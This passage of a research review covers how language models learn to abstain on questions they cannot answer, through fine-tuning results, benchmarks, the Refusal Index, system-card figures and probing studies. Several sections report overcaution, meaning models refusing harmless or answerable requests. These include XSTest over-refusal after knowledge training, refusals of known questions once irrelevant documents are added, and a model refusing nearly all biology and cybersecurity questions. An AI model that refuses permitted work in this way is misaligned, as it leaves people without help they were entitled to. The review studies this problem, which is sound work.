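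The next table shows what happened to Llama's refusals. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones.

| Llama 3 8B, in % | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 42.1 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 59.6 |
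| Safety only | 48.5 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 74.8 |

Knowledge training alone more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts, so teaching a model to say "I don't know" can also make it refuse requests it should answer. Later safety training reversed this increase but also removed some of the knowledge refusals. On Natural Questions, Llama's risk was 61% originally, 53% after knowledge training alone and 59% after both stages. Gemma kept more of the benefit. Its wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 34% to 15% of all questions, while its right answers fell by less than one percentage point.

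Son and colleagues suggest that putting safety training first makes a model less likely to respond in general. That fits the extra refusals on trivia, but safety training alone made all three models refuse fewer harmless prompts. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence on when a model refuses, but this can't explain the capability scores. Each stage alone lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy, to 42% and 50%, whereas using both in the better order raised it to 67%. Gemma's MMLU scores follow the same pattern. The study gives one result per condition, and the team picked the better order using these same benchmarks, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the size of the advantage.

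### Refusals that depend on an instruction

Many tests of refusal tell the model that it may refuse. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer in only half of their training prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

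Wang and colleagues report this result in a sentence, without a table. They used reinforcement learning, which may matter a great deal here. If the model never refused without the instruction, it had no refusals to learn from on that half of the prompts, whereas in SFT the training data supply them. The result is therefore a reason to test with more than one kind of prompt, but it doesn't prove that refusal-aware SFT would fail in the same way. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation.

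Refusals carried over much better with the instruction. The main experiment used short factual questions, mathematics problems (a quarter of them unanswerable) and long answers. For short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so in theory answering has a higher expected score than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. The table shows the version in which a judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning on long answers.

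| In % | Unanswerable mathematics refused | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2025, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, before | 40.6 | 1.9 | 51.1 | 49.2 | 39.2 |
| MiMo 7B, after | 84.4 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, before | 5.5 | 2.7 | 70.6 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, after | 74.2 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 62.5 | 47.5 |

After training, Qwen3 answered about 15% of SimpleQA's questions instead of 73%, but 88% of the answers it still gave were wrong. The test of unanswerable mathematics contained no answerable problems, so it can't measure over-refusal, though the AIME scores partly do. MiMo's AIME scores rose by 13 to 16 points, while Qwen3's stayed level on one year's problems and fell by 2.5 points on the other. When the judge saw only the final answer, Qwen3 lost about 7 points on both.

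Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen3's losses to training data of lower quality than the developer's own, rather than to refusal training. Their conclusion that teaching refusals does not harm other tasks is too strong, because they never trained a model on the same data without the reward for refusing.

Qwen3 also became more cautious in long answers, although it was rewarded for refusing only in short ones. It learned to decline about 30% of requests for biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 8.0, and the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 76%. Wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while right answers became more common only later. Stopping early would therefore produce a model that has learned to refuse but has gained little knowledge.

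### Refusals with retrieved documents

Many deployed systems search for documents and add them to the prompt. This changes which questions a model can answer, but refusal labels are usually based on what it could answer without documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared R-Tuning with training that puts documents in the prompt. One version of this training used only irrelevant documents, and the target was the right answer if the model could already give it and "I don't know" otherwise. Another version mixed useful and irrelevant documents, and the target was always the right answer.

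The table covers Qwen2.5 7B on Chinese factual questions. Right answers are given as a share of all questions, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on questions that the original model could answer without documents.

| In % | Right, no documents | Right, ten irrelevant | Right, one useful and nine irrelevant | Over-refusal, no documents | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant | Over-refusal, one useful and nine irrelevant |
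|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 10.7 | 86.3 | 0 | 35.5 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 32.0 | 8.3 | 79.3 | 10.5 | 67.8 | 6.6 |
| Trained with irrelevant documents | 40.4 | 33.4 | 64.3 | 3.9 | 27.0 | 17.1 |
| Trained with both kinds | 44.0 | 43.0 | 82.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When given irrelevant documents, even the original model refused to answer more than a third of the questions it knew. R-Tuning nearly doubled that share and made correct answers less common. A combined score doesn't show this decline because it also counts justified refusals as correct, and it rose from 29% to 46%.

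R-Tuning's effect on calibration also depended on the documents supplied with the question. The Brier score improved from 0.245 to 0.191 without documents, but worsened from 0.325 to 0.408 with ten irrelevant documents and from 0.079 to 0.127 when one of the ten was useful. A calibration test that used only questions without documents would have shown only the improvement.

Training with irrelevant documents largely solved the problem it targeted but made the model worse at using a helpful document. When one was present, its right answers fell from 86% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues explain that refusal-tuned models tend to decline questions outside their own knowledge even when a document contains the answer. The version trained with both kinds of document avoided over-refusal but never refused, even on questions it answered wrongly.

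Another experiment used an outside estimator to compare the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. If the model is confident without them, the software keeps that answer; otherwise, it may refuse. For the model trained with irrelevant documents, this cut over-refusal from 27% to 18% in the hardest setting, where all ten documents were irrelevant. The combined score rose from 62% to 73%. The thresholds were chosen on a separate development set, but a real system would face a changing mix of good and bad search results.

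### Tracing refusals to training examples

If refusal behaviour transfers unevenly, the reason may lie in particular training examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, searched for these examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The influence of an example $z$ is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

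where $L(z)$ is the loss on that example, $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss, and $f$ measures how probable the model finds refusals on 300 unanswerable questions. A positive value predicts that giving the example more weight will make such refusals more likely.

The training data were 64,000 ordinary instructions with responses. For example, a refusal to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland had a positive score, while a confident comparison of two obscure pieces of music had a negative score.

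The team then retrained four models after changing the 1,600 examples with the highest or lowest scores. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with refusals had a clear effect. The table compares the original data with two rewritten versions, one that changes random examples and one that changes the examples with the lowest scores.

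| In % | Unanswerable questions refused: original | Random examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten | Justified refusals: original | Lowest-scoring rewritten | Correct decisions: original | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 63.8 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
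| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 70.0 |

"Justified refusals" is the share of refusals that were correct, and "correct decisions" counts both correct refusals and correct choices to answer. Rewriting 2.5% of the data increased OLMo 2 7B's refusal rate on unanswerable questions by 16 percentage points. Its share of correct decisions did not change, so extra refusals of answerable questions cancelled out the gain. Only Gemma's share of correct decisions rose, by just over one point.

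The gains in refusal were also largest on questions with no known answer and questions based on a false premise, the two kinds used to compute the scores. On questions that lacked necessary details, rewriting the selected examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones. This narrow effect is useful if a developer wants to change one kind of refusal, but training on some kinds of unanswerable question may do little for others.

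General capability changed little. OLMo 2 1B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, but rewriting random examples lowered it slightly more, to 35.5%. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by about a point or less. In a separate test with safety refusals, the same kind of rewriting could lower OLMo 2 7B's XSTest score from 0.52 to 0.25 because the model refused more harmless prompts.

Luo and colleagues scored examples one at a time but always changed at least 800 together, so they did not measure how much any single example matters. Their rewritten refusals also did not depend on whether the model knew the answer. The experiment thus tests how a refusal habit spreads, and provides less evidence about labels matched to a model's knowledge.

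### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of refusals on unfamiliar questions. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly. Some questions have no known answer, lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. Others ask for a subjective judgement or depend on outdated information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

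Reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems at length, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. One likely cause is that the training grades answers only as right or wrong, so models get no reward for recognising an impossible problem. Results for Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model, fit this explanation. The model refused only 5.5% of unanswerable mathematics problems until further training included such problems and rewarded refusals.

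*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have some internal sign that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so. If that holds generally, better training could improve their refusals without teaching them anything new about mathematics. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not describe current models.

AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model recognizes questions that no one can answer, such as those with a false premise, whereas refusal-aware tuning teaches a model to decline questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer, such as trivia that another model might know. A model trained to spot impossible questions from their wording might still invent the birthday of an obscure politician.

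### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for answerable factual questions, intended to separate how well a model refuses from how often it refuses. The score, called the Refusal Index, is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong. Like AUROC, it measures discrimination. A value of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that refusals are unrelated to errors.

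One response per question doesn't reveal either probability, so the test takes two passes. In the first, the model may refuse. In the second, it has to answer the questions it refused. This gives four counts, for refused and answered questions that the model gets right or wrong. The method then assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold and errs when the second does. The software finds the $\rho$ that best fits the four counts and converts it to a rank correlation:

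$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and would get 36 of those wrong if forced to answer. It answers the other 60 and gets 30 wrong. If refusals were unrelated to errors, the model would get about 26 of the 40 refused questions wrong. The best fit is $\rho\approx0.67$, which gives a Refusal Index of about 0.65.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on SimpleQA and four other datasets. They gave five of the models prompts that ranged from mildly to very cautious. Across these prompts, the standard deviation of a model's refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean. For the Refusal Index the average was 9%, although Gemma 3 12B reached 23%. Telling a model to be careful therefore changed how often it refused far more than how well it chose which questions to refuse. A model's family was the best predictor of its index, and neither size nor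 accuracy predicted it well.

The index also fell in an unfamiliar setting. For five open models, it averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, 0.32 when the prompt contained a text without the answer, and 0.24 when it contained contradictory texts. Irrelevant documents caused similar trouble for the models Zhou and colleagues tested.

A model with a high index isn't necessarily useful, because the index doesn't measure how many questions the model answers. The index also depends on the forced answers being the model's best attempts, and it needs about 25% more questions to be as stable as simpler scores.

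### Figures for released models

The Refusal Index study reports wrong answers and refusals separately on SimpleQA for models from three large companies. Wrong answers are all responses other than right answers and refusals. The prompts invited the models to refuse, so the rates do not describe their normal behaviour.

| SimpleQA, in % | Right | Wrong | Refused | Risk | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
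| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34 | 60 | 6 | 64 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 19 | 39 | 42 | 68 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 9 | 6 | 85 | 42 | 0.52 |

GPT-4.1 gave almost four times as many right answers as Claude Sonnet 4, and ten times as many wrong ones. Claude also seems to have been better at refusing the questions it would have got wrong. Its 95% interval on the Refusal Index was 0.45 to 0.60, compared with 0.19 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1. All three models are from 2025, and each company has since released much stronger ones.

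*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent figures for an internal set of difficult factual questions that the models answered without searching the web. Mythos Preview was right on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the remaining 27%. It therefore answered 87% of the questions (its coverage), and 31% of those answers were wrong (its risk). Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was right on 41% of the questions.

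In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower. If its other answers stayed the same, the model was right on a little under half of the additional questions it answered. This would be expected if both models knew about the same amount and the newer one had a lower threshold for answering, but a model that knew more and was worse at choosing when to refuse could produce the same totals.

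Other system cards describe the problem in words. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly fewer hallucinations than for Sonnet 4.6, but more over-refusal on safety grounds in coding tests related to cybersecurity.

Independent scores can mix safety refusals with refusals that reflect a model's uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one composite benchmark to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluator, Artificial Analysis, included the older model's answers in the score. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published one score that included such answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity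 questions. A reader who saw only the total number of refusals could mistake these safety refusals for signs of uncertainty.

Even an accurate count of right answers, wrong answers and refusals doesn't show which training method produced them. Companies disclose little about their training, and successive models can differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning data, rewards and system prompts all at once. Wrong answers could fall because of refusal labels, a penalty for errors in reinforcement learning, or just greater factual knowledge. To tell these causes apart, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without one of these training stages and count the wrong answers and refusals each time, as Son and colleagues did with much smaller models.

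## Studies of what models represent internally

Fine-tuning can align a model's confidence with correctness only if something inside the model tracks correctness. Researchers look for such a signal with probes and interventions. If a probe can predict correctness from hidden states, the information is present, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output, which can show that the model does use the information.

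### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence that a model can learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, with an added output for the probability of "I know". Unlike labels based on a threshold, these labels record how often the model is right.

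The table shows results for a 52-billion-parameter model. One version was trained only on TriviaQA, and the other on every listed task except GSM8K. For both scores, a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly more than half the time.

| Test questions | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
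| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (completing stories) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. The version trained on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were too low. On LAMBADA, its probabilities were low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give.

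The prediction also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, although training had used no such articles.

A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Each model's average prediction was higher on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right (46.3% versus 40.8% for the first model, and 47.7% versus 40.9% for the second). The predictions therefore contain some information about the particular model, but not much. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of Mistral and Llama 2.

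The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its own success. It doesn't show that the pretrained model already represented this information, because the training changed the whole model.

### Recall of facts and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling facts about the subject of a question, not whether its answer is true. They distinguish two kinds of false answer:

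- An associated error draws on a real link in the model's memory. A model that connects Barack Obama with Chicago may answer that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.
- An unassociated error has no such link behind it, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about.

Researchers asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

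Intervening by blocking the name shows that the model uses its stored information about the person to produce associated errors as well as correct answers. The study then tested whether several detection methods could distinguish correct answers from each kind of error.

| AUROC, Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
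| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which contain no information about the model's answer, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Most of these errors concern obscure people. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the shares were 34% and 14%.

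Cheang and colleagues also tested what a model can learn from these states through refusal-aware tuning. They trained one model to refuse 1,000 questions with unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training a second model directly on associated errors raised refusals of such errors only to 33%.

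The definition of associated errors partly explains these results, because it selects the errors that depend most strongly on the subject and are therefore most like correct answers. The team acknowledges this, and found the same similarity when they disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last token instead. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth even for associated errors. Training on more than 1,000 errors, or for more than one epoch with a small adapter, might make better use of this information.

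### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the accuracy signal in unchanged models. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B answer each question 50 times, then trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. The information was thus already present before the model answered, though a probe applied only to the question may again be measuring the question's difficulty.

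A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances of solving a problem without attempting it. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles, so the two signals had almost nothing in common. After Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, a new accuracy probe still had 72% to 96% of the original's explanatory power.

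They then tested the confidence direction by computing a steering vector, the average difference between hidden states when the model stated high and low confidence, and adding or subtracting it while the model generated text. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with the strongest addition and 18% with the strongest subtraction. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it states its confidence. The vector came from prompts that told the model how cautious to be, so it may partly represent following that instruction.

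Miao and Ungar did not steer along the accuracy direction, so their experiments leave open whether the model uses that signal. They used the signal to correct the model's stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, they chose the amount of steering that would make stated confidence match the probe's prediction. ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. The improvement depends on the probe, which they trained on graded answers. They did not compare this method with showing users the probe's prediction, which would be simpler.

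The relation between the signals also changed with the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the average difference in hidden states between high and low confidence had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 with the average difference between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as $-0.63$. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the request is a more likely cause.

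If a model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately before calibration fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has to connect them. ConfTuner improves the ranking of right and wrong answers, which suggests that fine-tuning can make this connection. Measuring the directions for accuracy and stated confidence before and after such training would test this explanation.

### Restricting fine-tuning to chosen directions

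Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used internal directions to guide fine-tuning. Their method, DART, takes these directions from ambiguous sentences instead of from right and wrong answers. "John and Anna are married", for example, is ambiguous until "to each other" is added. They averaged the difference in hidden states between the ambiguous and clear versions of about 900 sentences, which gave one direction for each of four types of ambiguity.

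The loss for training question $i$ is

$$L_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,L_{\text{CE},i}+\lambda_i\,\bigl\|(I-P)(h_i-h_{0,i})\bigr\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CE},i}$ is the cross-entropy on the right answer, and $h_{0,i}$ and $h_i$ are the hidden states at one chosen layer in the original and the fine-tuned model. The matrix $P$ keeps the part of the change in hidden state that lies along the four directions, and the loss penalises the rest, which $I-P$ keeps. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the model's probability of the right answer. When it is 0.9, the cross-entropy has a weight of only 0.1, so the model learns mainly from questions it gets wrong.

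This weighting alone should reduce the kind of overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers, so Nikas and colleagues also ran DART with random directions. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous. Calibration error is a version of ECE without bins, AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for deciding when to rely on an answer, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference.

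| Method | Calibration error | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering towards ambiguity | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement. DART lowered calibration error further, but its confidence was no more useful for decisions than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its answers were slightly worse. On multiple-choice questions, DART was better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning across seven models, with little change in accuracy. The gains were generally smaller for stated confidence than for answer probabilities.

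The comparison with random directions shows that the choice of directions matters for calibration, but not that models judge their own correctness by how ambiguous a question is. Steering along the same directions had little effect on calibration, and in some settings it worked no better than steering along random ones. Nikas and colleagues also caution that the directions may represent something other than ambiguity.

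### Interventions on refusal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that have no answer. Before the model wrote its first token, they subtracted the highest score of any token that begins a refusal from the highest score of any other token. The sign of this difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or refuse (negative) in 97.6% of cases.

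Across ten models and three datasets, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. As with a probe, this AUROC shows that information about answerability is present. But the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, so that information often fails to produce a refusal.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head, which moves information between tokens, and every MLP layer, which processes each token separately. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second loss term pushed all gates open or all gates shut. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed shut despite the pressure to open promote refusal. In the median model, 5.2% of the parts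 fell into one of these two groups. The parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers.

Changing these parts changed the models' decisions. The table shows the effect of amplifying their output up to threefold.

| | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answering parts amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Refusal parts amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

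The two error rates sum to between 61 and 63 points in every row, so amplification moved the threshold for answering without making the models better at choosing which questions to refuse. Removing the answering parts made the models worse at this choice, lowering the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random parts. It also made them answer more unanswerable questions. The answering parts therefore both promote answering and help separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

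A small network that read the output of these parts made the right decision 81.4% of the time, while the sign of the margin was right 69.2% of the time. The network wrongly refused only 12.7% of answerable questions. A network that read random parts did no better than the margin. But HaMI, a detector that reads full hidden states, reached 79%, so much of the useful information is also available outside the circuit.

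Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide causal evidence about how a model represents missing knowledge. They took questions about real things, swapped in invented names, and computed the average difference in Qwen3-4B's hidden states between the two versions. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model refuse more questions, including answerable ones, and subtracting it made the model refuse fewer questions about invented things. Random directions had no effect. Similar directions for ambiguous and harmful questions also affected refusals of the other kinds. Son and colleagues likewise found a large shared direction for knowledge and safety refusals, before and after refusal tuning.

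### Which errors leave an internal trace

Most of these findings concern different errors, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so it can be high even when a detector does poorly on a rare kind of error. In the Llama 3 8B data from Cheang and colleagues, 16% of errors were associated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest would score $0.16\times0.69+0.84\times0.93$, or about 0.89, on all errors. The 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues found on TriviaQA is therefore compatible with poor detection of associated errors.

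The interventions on refusal don't settle the matter either, because neither study shows that a model would refuse rather than give a false answer about a familiar person. The circuit study covers unanswerable questions but not wrong answers to answerable ones. Itai and colleagues found a direction that separates invented names from real ones, which is close to separating unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones.

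*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses different categories but also finds that overall scores can mislead. It reports that detection methods based on uncertainty did best on responses that already expressed uncertainty, which it does not count as hallucinations. Among these methods, those based on the model's internal states did best on confabulations and those based on its words did worst.

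Researchers still disagree about how to fix poorly calibrated stated confidence. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model already has the information it needs but fails to express it. That is plausible for mathematics problems of varying difficulty, where their probe worked well. For associated errors, most of the necessary information seems to be missing from the hidden states, so training a model to express what those states contain would help little. Testing the accuracy probe separately on associated errors would show how far each account holds.

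The difference also matters for refusal labels. Associated errors look like correct answers internally, so labelling them "I don't know" creates the static conflicts that Zhu and colleagues blame for over-refusal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs. This could remove some conflicts, but a model with a strong false association would probably still give the wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding outside evidence, such as retrieved documents or a fact-checker, to catch such errors.
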